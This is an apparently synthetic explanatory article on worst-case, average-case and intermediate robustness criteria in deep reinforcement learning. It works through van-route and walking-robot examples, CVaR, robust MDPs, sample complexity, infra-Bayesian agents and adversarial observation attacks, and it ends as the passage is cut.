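# Worst-case and average-case robustness in deep reinforcement learning agents

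## Two ways to say that an agent is robust

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers call an agent robust if it keeps performing well when conditions differ from those in training. This can mean that it does well on average over the conditions it meets, or that it does acceptably in the worst condition its designers agreed to consider. An agent can have either property without the other, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

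The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and nobody can simply read from its weights what it will do in a state it has never encountered.

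One run of the task produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their total, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Most tasks involve chance, so the same policy yields different returns on different runs. Training therefore usually maximizes the expected return, which is the mean return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

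### Average case and worst case

Expected return settles what "doing well" means within a single MDP, but robustness concerns a whole family of them. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed that much of the field tested policies in exactly the environment that had trained them, and that such policies often failed after even slight changes. The survey describes a family of MDPs by a context, which for a self-driving car would include the weather, the light and the road surface. The context stays the same during a run and can change between runs. Write R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in condition c. The average-case criterion scores a policy by

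$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \sum_{c} p(c)\, R(\pi, c)$$

where p is a stated probability distribution over conditions. The distribution for training need not match the one for judging. In Procgen, a suite of games whose levels a program generates, researchers usually train a policy on 200 levels and then measure its average return over the full range of levels.

The worst-case criterion drops the probabilities and keeps only a list:

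$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{c \in U} R(\pi, c)$$

The list U is called the uncertainty set, and choosing the policy with the highest worst-case score is called maximin. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial on the case where the transition probabilities are uncertain, describes the calculation as a game. The agent picks actions to raise the return, and an imaginary adversary, usually called "nature", picks probabilities from the set to lower it. If nature can pick new probabilities at every step instead of only once, it has at least as many options, so the guaranteed return either stays the same or falls.

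The worst-case formula still contains an average, because R(π, c) is the mean over the randomness that remains within condition c. An agent with a worst-case score of 60 can therefore return 20 on a single run, provided that other runs under the same condition return enough to keep the mean at 60 or above. Which sources of randomness count as part of the condition is a modelling decision. Kirk and colleagues note that one could include a simulator's random seed in the condition, which would make the worst case the worst single run. They leave the seed to chance because nobody controls it outside a simulator.

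### Two routes, three kinds of weather

The driver of a delivery van must commit to one of two routes before knowing the weather. Route A is fast but exposed, and route B is slow but sheltered. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the weather fully determines the return on each route.

| Condition | Probability | Return on route A | Return on route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.70 | 100 | 70 |
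| Rain | 0.25 | 90 | 70 |
| Ice | 0.05 | 0 | 60 |

Route A has an average return of 0.70 × 100 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.05 × 0 = 92.5, and route B has an average of 69.5. In the worst case, A returns 0 and B returns 60. Route A is therefore better under the average-case criterion, and route B is better under the worst-case criterion.

Route A's 92.5 is an average over many trips, and no single trip returns it. The driver can't tell from it how A does in any one kind of weather, because a road that returned 92.5 in sun, rain and ice alike would have the same average. The average also depends on how often each kind of weather is expected. If ice becomes more common while the ratio of dry days to rainy days stays the same, A's average falls below B's once ice takes up about 31% of days. At 40%, A averages 58.4 and B averages 66.

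The average has a large practical advantage because it can be estimated from a fair sample of trips. But a fair sample can easily miss the ice. If each of 20 test drives has a 5% chance of meeting ice, the probability that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the tester would then record an average near 97 for route A with no failures. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 runs, a thousand test runs would miss it nine times out of ten. Establishing a worst case over a large set requires a deliberate search for failures, or a proof.

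Route B guarantees a return of at least 60 whether ice comes one day in twenty or every day, and even if a competitor could choose the weather. Choosing it lowers the average return by 23 points. The guarantee covers only the conditions in the set, which are dry roads, rain and ice, so the van may return far less than 60 if the sheltered road floods. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) explains more generally that a set that is too narrow leaves the agent vulnerable to reasonable conditions that nobody listed, while one that is too broad makes it overcautious.

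The van example shows the trouble with a broad set. If we add a total closure, in which every route returns 0, both routes have a worst case of 0. The criterion then gives no reason to prefer B, although B is still much better on ice. The same problem arises in training. As Lanier and colleagues point out, an adversary that can pose an insoluble task will learn to pose it. The agent then gets little practice on hard tasks it could have solved. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to disturbances that compound along a run, so an attack that is too strong can wipe out the learning signal, and one that is too weak produces hardly any robustness. One response is to score policies by environment regret, the gap in one condition between a policy's return and the best return any policy could get there. An impossible condition then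 adds nothing to the score.

### Criteria in between

A firm that sends out vans every day might accept some loss on icy days without accepting any loss whatever. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that bank regulators also use, expresses this kind of preference. It is the average return over the worst stated fraction α of outcomes. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give a formula that also works when outcomes come in lumps, as the van's do:

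$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_\beta(Z)\, d\beta$$

Here Z is the return and VaR_β, the value at risk, is its β-quantile, the smallest value z such that at least a fraction β of outcomes lie at or below z. The formula gives the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 10%, that fraction for route A consists of all the ice, which makes up 5% of outcomes, and another 5% of rain, so the average is (0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 90) / 0.10 = 45. For route B, the average is (0.05 × 60 + 0.05 × 70) / 0.10 = 65.

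| Worst fraction counted | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 60 |
| 10% | 45 | 65 |
| 20% | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 30% | 75 | 68.3 |
| 100% (plain average) | 92.5 | 69.5 |

Between 5% and 30%, the scores follow 90 − 4.5/α for A and 70 − 0.5/α for B, and the two curves cross at exactly 20%. Route B is therefore better if the firm cares about the worst tenth of its days, and route A is better if it cares about the worst third. The firm has to choose that fraction itself, because the mathematics does not determine it.

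CVaR is also the worst average that an adversary can produce by changing the forecast's probabilities, provided that no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before and the total stays at 1. At α = 10% the limit is tenfold, so the adversary can raise ice from 5% to 50%. Against route A it puts the other 50% on rain, and the average is 45, the same figure as before. At α = 5% it can make ice certain, which gives the worst case, and at α = 100% it cannot change anything, which gives the plain average. Godbout and Durand point out that an event with probability zero stays at zero, because the adversary can only multiply probabilities. If the forecast omits floods, no choice of α will include them, whereas a designer can put a flood into an uncertainty set without knowing how likely it is.

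Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved a version of this result for agents that act over many steps in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). The adversary may distort the transition probabilities at each step, but it has a budget: the product of its distortions along any run must not exceed 1/α. With a budget of ten, an adversary that has made one icy bend five times likelier can make the next at most twice as likely. This adversary is weaker than one that can pick the worst probabilities at every step because, as Chow and colleagues write, "the worst cannot happen at each time". *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases a training method on the same equivalence.

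Finding the policy with the best CVaR is harder than the 2015 paper suggested. The best action can depend on the run's history as well as the current state, and Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm meant to handle this for all values of α at once. In 2023 Hau and colleagues constructed MDPs in which the algorithm returns a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand then constructed an MDP in which no single policy of the kind the algorithm looks for is best at every risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level. The equivalence between risk and model error still holds despite these results.

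In *EPOpt*, an early use of CVaR in deep reinforcement learning, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) applied it to differences between simulated bodies, using a one-legged hopping robot as their test case. Policies that they trained at one torso mass tended to fall over at slightly different masses. They then trained a policy on masses drawn at random around a mean, updating it on all the runs at first and later on only the worst tenth, because starting with the worst runs made learning unstable. The new policy hopped steadily over the whole tested range and lost almost no performance at any mass. Robustness therefore does not always require a sacrifice like the 23 points that the van gives up on route B. It can require almost none where one way of moving suits every condition, but neither of the van's roads is good in all weathers.

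Another intermediate criterion allows failures if they are rare. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed it for image classification in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*: a classifier should withstand all but a small fraction ρ of the allowed changes to an image. Applied to returns, the score is the highest value that the return falls below with probability at most ρ. At ρ = 5%, route A scores 90 and route B scores 70. At ρ = 4%, ice is too likely to be ignored, and the scores fall to 0 and 60. Unlike CVaR, this score does not depend on how bad the tolerated failures are. If the firm lost the van and its driver to ice, route A would still score 90 at ρ = 5%.

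Experiments by Robey and colleagues show how far robustness to most changes can be from robustness to all of them. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. Their method classified 93.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 88.6% of images withstood at least 99% of random changes, but accuracy was only 0.7% against an attacker who searched for a harmful change. A network given adversarial training, which uses changes chosen to make it fail, scored 84.4% on unaltered images, 82.3% on the 99% test and 47.1% under attack. Random noise seldom produces the harmful changes, but a search finds them quickly. Robey and colleagues also show theoretically that, in a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes of data, the accuracy lost by tolerating any fixed positive fraction ρ of failures shrinks towards zero as the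 number of dimensions grows, while the accuracy lost by tolerating none does not. Tolerating a small ρ seems sensible when the disturbance is sensor noise, but it is a poor choice when somebody is searching for the changes that cause failure.

### What may vary

Weather is only one kind of disturbance. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty simulated tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter the interaction between agent and environment. A disturbance may affect the agent's observations, as when the van's camera fogs over or a sensor reading arrives late, while the road stays the same. It may distort the reward signal, which matters while the agent is still learning. It may also change the dynamics, so that the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. In the benchmark, this can mean a longer torso on a walking robot, or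 different wind and friction.

The agent's own errors form another class. The machine may execute a different action from the one the policy chose, because a motor slips or a component malfunctions, and the policy can also choose badly. Tasks vary too, with new levels, new layouts or a new destination for the van, and the reward may change with them. Opponents and other agents form a further class. Kirk and colleagues remark that one can model other players as part of the dynamics and that the mathematics is the same, but researchers tend to use different methods for them. Unlike ice, an opponent that can learn will look for the policy's weak points.

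Most of these things can vary at random, which suits the average-case criterion, or be chosen by an adversary, which suits the worst-case one. Either kind of change can happen on every step or once per run. Gu and colleagues used a large language model as an adversary that receives the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the agent to act on. When they tested existing algorithms, including ones designed for robustness, many performed poorly on the harder tasks even when only one part of the exchange between agent and environment was disturbed. Designers usually make a policy robust to one type of disturbance, and a good score with noisy sensors is little evidence that the policy will work when the agent's body changes.

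### After something has gone wrong

Recovery concerns what an agent does after a failure, such as a robot falling over or a van going into a ditch. Control engineers have often conflated it with robustness. *Resilient Control* (2020) separates them, defining robustness as the ability to operate under a given level of disturbance and resilience, a term from ecology, as the ability to adapt and recover after a disruption. It proves that robustness and resilience optimise different objectives, and concludes that many applications may need both.

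Trained agents can have one kind of robustness without the other. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policies that recover well from unusual starting positions but fail under a steady push or constant sensor noise. It also describes policies that perform reliably under continuous disturbance but cannot recover from an unusual state, often because they encountered few such states in training.

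Recovery can be judged by either the average or the worst case, so it is not a third criterion. For example, a robot may get up after 95% of its falls but never from one particular position. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) studies how many disturbances it takes to break a strategy that would otherwise win. It considers both the expected number and worst cases that have a positive probability, because the expected number alone may not be enough.

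Recovery can greatly alter the comparison between the van's two routes. Suppose route A returns 0 on ice because the van slides into a ditch, and the firm fits a winch. If a van that has winched itself out still earns 70, route A's average rises only from 92.5 to 96, but its worst case rises from 0 to 70, which is better than route B's 60. Route A is then better on both criteria. This assumes the winch always works. If it works on half of the icy days, route A's expected return on ice is 35, and route B still has the better worst case. The winch has to work on more than six icy days in seven for route A to have the better worst case.

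## A robot that may fall more often than expected

Unlike the van's driver, who chooses a route once, a walking robot chooses an action at every step, and a risky step also endangers all later rewards. If the task is small and its designers know the range of each transition probability, they can compute the worst case exactly.

A robot has two states, standing and fallen, and two ways of walking. Walking fast earns a reward of 2 per step, but each fast step ends in a fall with probability p. Walking slowly earns 1 per step and never causes a fall. A fallen robot stays down and earns nothing (in a later section, it can get up again). The designers know only that p lies between 0.01 and 0.10, and they use a discount factor of 0.95.

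A robot that always walks fast earns 2 now and, with probability 1 − p, is still standing one step later with the same prospects. Its expected return F therefore satisfies F = 2 + 0.95(1 − p)F, which gives

$$F(p) = \frac{2}{1 - 0.95\,(1-p)}$$

Walking slowly for ever returns 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

| Fall probability | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.6 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 13.8 | 20 |
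| Even average of the two | 23.7 | 20 |

Walking fast is better by the average-case criterion, but walking slowly is better by the worst-case criterion. The two gaits are equally good at p = 1/19, or about 0.053. If p is either 0.01 or 0.10, walking fast is better on average unless the probability that p is 0.10 exceeds 69%.

The average of 23.7 assumes that p stays the same for a whole run. If p is instead redrawn at every step, taking the value 0.01 or 0.10 with equal probability, the robot falls with probability 0.055 per step, and the average return from walking fast is only 19.6. The average drops because most of the 23.7 comes from long runs at p = 0.01, which disappear when p keeps changing. The average-case criterion then also favours walking slowly.

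### Solving for the worst case

In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum over the transition probabilities:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here U(s, a) is the set of probabilities allowed after action a in state s. For the standing robot, the worst case is always p = 0.10, and the solution is V = 20. Walking slowly gives 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20, while one fast step gives 2 + 0.95 × 0.90 × 20 = 19.1.

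A computer can find the solution by starting with V = 0 everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. After n rounds, V is the best return that the robot can guarantee with n steps left. In this example, walking fast is better for the first ten rounds, even at p = 0.10, because a robot with few steps left has little future reward to lose by falling. From the eleventh round on, walking slowly is better.

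The method relies on rectangularity, the condition that nature chooses the transition probabilities separately in each state. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proved that the main results of ordinary planning carry over under a condition of this kind. *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) showed that the guaranteed return is the same whether the agent or nature commits first. If nature first committed to p = 0.10, for example, the robot would walk slowly and the return would again be 20.

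In the equation above, nature chooses the probabilities separately for each state and action, so the agent never needs to randomise. If nature must instead fix the probabilities for all of a state's actions together, before the agent's action is known, the agent may do better by randomising, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two states in which the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%.

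### When one unknown affects several states

In practice, one unknown often affects many states at once. Suppose the robot's path alternates between carpet and tiles, and its soles suit only one of them, but nobody knows which. A fast step ends in a fall 8% of the time on the bad surface and 1% of the time on the good one. Walking fast then returns at least 21.1 whichever surface is bad, compared with 20 for walking slowly. A rectangular set, however, allows both surfaces to be bad at once. Walking fast then seems to guarantee only 15.9, so the robot walks slowly.

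In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) explain that rectangular uncertainty sets can make a policy highly conservative, while fully general sets make the problem intractable. They study sets in which a limited number of shared factors determine the transition probabilities.

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst case of one fixed policy can be hard. Grand-Clément proves this with a puzzle about a road map. Each state is a city, and an agent with no choices moves along the roads. It starts at home and earns 1 whenever it is there. Nature picks the transition probabilities, but those leading out of each city must add up to 1, and so must those leading in. Because of the second requirement, nature can't choose the probabilities for each city separately.

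To keep the return low, nature must keep the agent away from home for as long as possible. The longest trip it can create visits each of the n cities once before returning home, which gives a return of 1/(1 − γⁿ). The worst-case return is that low only if the map has such a tour. A fast method for computing worst cases would therefore also quickly determine whether any given map has one. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, and nobody knows a fast method that solves it on every map.

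The agent may also need memory. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward of 1 and the other always leads to no reward. Nature decides at the start which is which, and the agent chooses on every second step. At γ = 0.95, the best policy without memory picks either action with equal probability each time and guarantees a return of 4.9. A policy that picks this way only once, then uses the result to take the rewarded action every time after that, guarantees 9.3.

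### Training a disturbance

A robot with a dozen joints has too many states to list, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the exact minimum with a trained opponent. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, one neural network controls the robot and learns to raise the return, while a second pushes the robot and learns to lower the return. The pushes change how the robot moves but don't tamper with its sensors, unlike the attacks in the next section.

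Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such methods need too much data because they do not explore deliberately. Their own algorithm, RH-UCRL, learns a model that predicts the robot's next state together with a margin of error, which shrinks as data accumulate. It then chooses two policies:

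- The robot's policy is the best maximin policy under the most favourable predictions within the margin, so the robot tries movements whose results are still uncertain.
- The adversary's policy is the most harmful one under the least favourable predictions, so the adversary tries disturbances that might turn out to be damaging.

The algorithm runs both policies on the real system, updates the model and repeats. At the end, it returns the robot policy with the best pessimistic score.

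Curi and colleagues prove a bound on the cumulative regret, measured against the best maximin policy. For some standard families of smooth models, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true dynamics stay within the margins of error and that the algorithm can solve the maximin problem for any given model. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for the neural networks in their experiments. The bound also grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

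The experiments used six simulated machines, including a hopper, a walker and an inverted pendulum, which has to balance a pole. Curi and colleagues trained RH-UCRL for 200 episodes and Pinto's method for 1,000. To measure the worst case, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. No algorithm had the highest average return on every machine, but RH-UCRL clearly had the highest worst-case returns overall. A version without an adversary often had a good average return but a poor worst-case return.

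On the pendulum, only RH-UCRL still balanced the pole against the new adversary. Two other methods had learned to balance it against the opponents they trained with, but failed against the new one. Success against a training opponent is therefore weak evidence about the worst case. RH-UCRL's own scores may also overstate its worst-case performance, because an adversary trained for more than 200 episodes might find something worse. Pinto's method did badly in these tests, but Curi and colleagues attribute this to its need for more data, so the tests do not show how well it would do with enough.

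RH-UCRL also matched or beat the version without an adversary on average return in most of the environments. Curi and colleagues suggest that the adversary helps by pushing the robot into situations it would not otherwise have explored. In a separate test, they changed the machines' masses, and RH-UCRL's return stayed nearly constant on all but the walker. On the pendulum, a simpler adversary chose a small mass early in training and never changed it, and the resulting policy did poorly at other masses.

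### The price in data

The robust Bellman equation starts from nominal transition probabilities, and designers usually have to estimate these from samples. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a robust policy requires more samples than an ordinary one. They assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action on request. With S states, A actions and a permitted error ε in the value, the ordinary problem needs a number of samples proportional to

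$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The answer for the robust problem depends on how the designers measure nature's departure from the nominal probabilities.

One measure is total variation, the amount of probability that nature may move from some next states to others. Raising a 1% chance of falling to 10% moves 0.09. If nature may move up to σ for every state and action, Shi and colleagues prove that the robust problem needs

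$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2 \max\{1-\gamma,\ \sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This is never more than the ordinary problem requires, and at γ = 0.95 and σ = 0.20 it is about a quarter as much. An adversary that can send the agent towards the worst state at every step narrows the gap in value between good and bad states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap falls from about 20 to about 5, so an error in an estimated probability does less harm.

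The chi-squared (χ²) divergence gives the opposite result. It measures changes relative to the nominal probabilities, so a rare event can become many times more likely while adding little to the divergence. For sets of size around 1, Shi and colleagues prove that the robust problem needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as the ordinary one, or 20 times at γ = 0.95. For very large sets, the number of samples needed keeps growing with their size.

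With a χ² set, a small error in estimating the chance of a rare event can change the walking robot's decision. A total-variation set of size 0.09 and a χ² set of size 0.82 both allow the chance of a fall to rise from 1% to 10%. Suppose that a small sample leads the designers to estimate the nominal chance at 0.2%. The worst case in the total-variation set is then 9.2%, and the robot still walks slowly. The worst case in the χ² set is only 4.2%, which is below the switching point of 5.3%, so the robot walks fast.

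Rare events also matter for uncertainty sets based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of relative change. According to *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), once such a set is large enough, the problem becomes finding the policy whose worst possible path is best. The number of samples needed is then proportional to the number of state–action pairs, SA, divided by the smallest non-zero transition probability. If that probability is 1%, the designers need on the order of a hundred samples per state and action, which is roughly enough to see the event happen.

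Shi and colleagues' results concern discounted returns. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) study the average reward per step over an unlimited run, again with total-variation sets. Their results depend on the span H, which is how much more total reward an agent can collect by starting in the best state instead of the worst. They prove that the adversary can lower the best achievable average by at most σH. Designers who can accept an error larger than that can plan with the nominal probabilities and need no extra samples. If they want more precision, and H is about the same with and without the adversary, the number of samples they need rises from roughly SA·H/ε² to SA(H + σH²)/ε², which is three times as many when H = 20 and σ = 0.1.

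Shi and colleagues, who found that total-variation robustness requires no extra samples, use the same σ for every state and action. Yang and colleagues allow σ to be smaller for some of them, just as the robot's designers are unsure only about fast steps, so the two results need not conflict.

These average-reward results do not cover a robot that can fall permanently, because they assume that the long-run average is the same from every starting state. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) relaxes the conditions on which states must be reachable from which, but its bound for learning a policy grows with the inverse square of the smallest non-zero transition probability, which is a factor of 10,000 when that probability is 1%. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) covers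 permanent falls by allowing the average to depend on the starting state. It deals with planning when the uncertainty set is already known.

Dropping the discount also changes the decision. If p is above zero, a robot that always walks fast eventually falls, so its long-run average reward is 0, while walking slowly averages 1. The switching point therefore drops from 0.053 to zero, and walking slowly is better even at p = 0.0001.

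### When the true world lies outside the set

The robot's guarantee does not cover a p above 0.10, just as the van's did not cover a flood. Grand-Clément notes that if designers build the set from data using a method that captures the true probabilities 95% of the time, the guarantee holds at least 95% of the time.

Suppose engineers test the robot in a laboratory, where they can pick it up if it falls, and it takes 56 fast steps without falling. They can then conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 0.053, which makes walking fast the robust choice. If they were unlucky and p is really 0.15, walking fast returns 10.4, about half the return from walking slowly.

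The case for walking slowly also has a weak point, because it depends on a slow robot never falling. If the robot falls on 1% of its slow steps, its return is 16.8, below the guaranteed 20. The ranking can even reverse if the designers start from nominal fall probabilities of 1% for fast steps and zero for slow ones, and allow either to rise by up to 9 percentage points. In the worst case, walking fast then returns 13.8 and walking slowly returns 7.4, because a slow robot runs nearly the same risk at each step for half the reward.

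The choice of measure determines whether the set can include that possibility. As Lu and colleagues define them, sets based on KL divergence ignore events with a nominal probability of zero, as CVaR does. Total-variation sets can include a kind of fall that has never appeared in the data. A designer who chooses a measure for mathematical convenience may therefore unintentionally decide whether the set allows slow steps to cause a fall.

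### An agent that learns without a full set of probabilities

A Bayesian agent gives each possible world a prior probability and updates these probabilities as it learns. If the true world is not among its hypotheses, the agent can become confident in a wrong one. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, lets an agent leave some probabilities unspecified and judge each option by the worst case they allow. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

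The infra-Bayesian agent stores a finite list of evaluators. Each one scores a policy by multiplying an expected return by a weight and adding an offset. The agent takes the lowest score as the policy's value and chooses the policy with the highest value. After an observation, it moves the expected value of the outcomes that did not happen into the offset, where a Bayesian agent would discard those outcomes. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. With only one evaluator, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent, which Aryal and colleagues confirmed in four test problems.

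Aryal and colleagues then tested the agent on bandits, problems in which it repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms. In one test, arm 1 paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism could change both at every step. The agent always picked arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst it loses 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while an agent that always picks arm 1 can lose 0.5. This is a weak test of the framework, because the Bayesian agent did worse only when its prior favoured arm 1. As they acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have picked arm 2.

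A second test included a trap. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the 70% arm occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median cumulative regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
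| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent had an advantage only over a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly wrong. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution led to about a hundred times the regret of a well-informed Bayesian agent. Its cumulative regret also grows in proportion to the number of steps, so its regret per step does not shrink with experience.

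So far the design handles only stateless problems with few hypotheses and a finite number of outcomes. In a stateless problem, the agent faces the same arms on its next turn even after losing 1,000. It cannot yet plan for a robot that may be unable to continue after its next step.

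## Atari games and simulated robots with perturbed sensors

The walking robot always had correct information about whether it was standing or had fallen, and only the effects of its steps were uncertain. A real machine gets information about its state from cameras and other sensors, which can be wrong because of noise or tampering. The agent then acts on incorrect information, even though the world responds to its actions as expected.

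Very small errors in what an agent observes can ruin its performance. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a standard agent to play Pong, an Atari video game of table tennis, and it won every game 21–0. When an attacker changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the agent lost every game 0–21.

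As with the photographs that Robey and colleagues altered, random errors may do almost no harm even when an attacker's errors of the same size do a lot. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Its return was 5,381 with accurate sensors, 5,329 with random errors, and −3,107 when an attacker chose errors within the same limits.

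### A false reading of a true state

Zhang and colleagues call their model a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) for each state s, containing the states that an adversary may show the agent in place of s. Each step has four parts:

1. The environment is in state s, which the adversary knows.
2. The adversary picks a false state ŝ from B(s).
3. The agent sees ŝ and chooses an action according to its policy.
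4. The environment produces a reward and a next state from that action and the true state s.

In most experiments, B(s) allows every number in the observation to change by up to a limit ε. For Atari games the numbers are pixel values, and for simulated robots they are joint angles, speeds and similar readings, rescaled to comparable ranges. A single limit treats all sensors as equally unreliable, and *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) proposes testing policies with limits that differ between readings.

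The worst-case value of a fixed policy π satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The robust Bellman equation in the previous section took a minimum over transition probabilities. Here those probabilities are known, and the minimum is over the agent's observations. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the false states it shows the agent and its reward is the agent's loss. A small MDP of this kind can be solved exactly, and in a large one the attacker can learn by reinforcement learning.

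Finding the best policy is harder than finding the best attack. An agent with accurate sensors can choose its action separately in each state. In an SA-MDP, an agent without memory must respond to a given observation in the same way whatever the true state is, so a change that improves its response in one state can worsen it in another.

### Three states and no best policy

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example that has three states and two actions. The agent can stay or move on, from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. It earns a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time.

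With accurate sensors, the best policy is to move on from state 1 and stay in states 2 and 3. This policy earns a return of 100 from any starting state. Under attack, it earns 0 because the agent takes the wrong action in every state. The adversary shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, so the agent stays, and it shows state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so the agent moves on.

| Policy | Attacked return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
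|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move on with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The last four policies do not depend on observations, so the adversary cannot affect them. The coin-tossing policy guarantees a return of 50 from every state, which no deterministic policy can do. However, staying nine times out of ten returns more from all three states.

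None of these policies is best in every state, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no memoryless policy can be. A memoryless policy that was best in every state would have to match the 100 that always staying earns from states 2 and 3. Since the adversary can show it any observation in those states, it would have to stay after every observation. It would then earn nothing from state 1, less than a policy that tosses a coin. A designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most.

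Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would remove the conflict. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to prove that it does not. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can get a return of 100 without using its sensors, by moving on once and then staying forever. An agent that knows it starts in state 2 can also get 100 by staying from the beginning. If the adversary shows the agent the same thing in both cases, the agent must choose its first action the same way in both, and no first action is right for both.

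Memory helps an agent that doesn't know where it starts. It can make one random choice to move on zero, one or two times and then stay forever. Whatever the starting state, two of the three choices return 99 or more and the third returns 0, so the agent guarantees an expected return of about 66. Kaplowitz and colleagues also prove that a maximin policy always exists once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. Their algorithm approximates this policy, and they have run it on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead.

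### When the ordinary optimum is also robust

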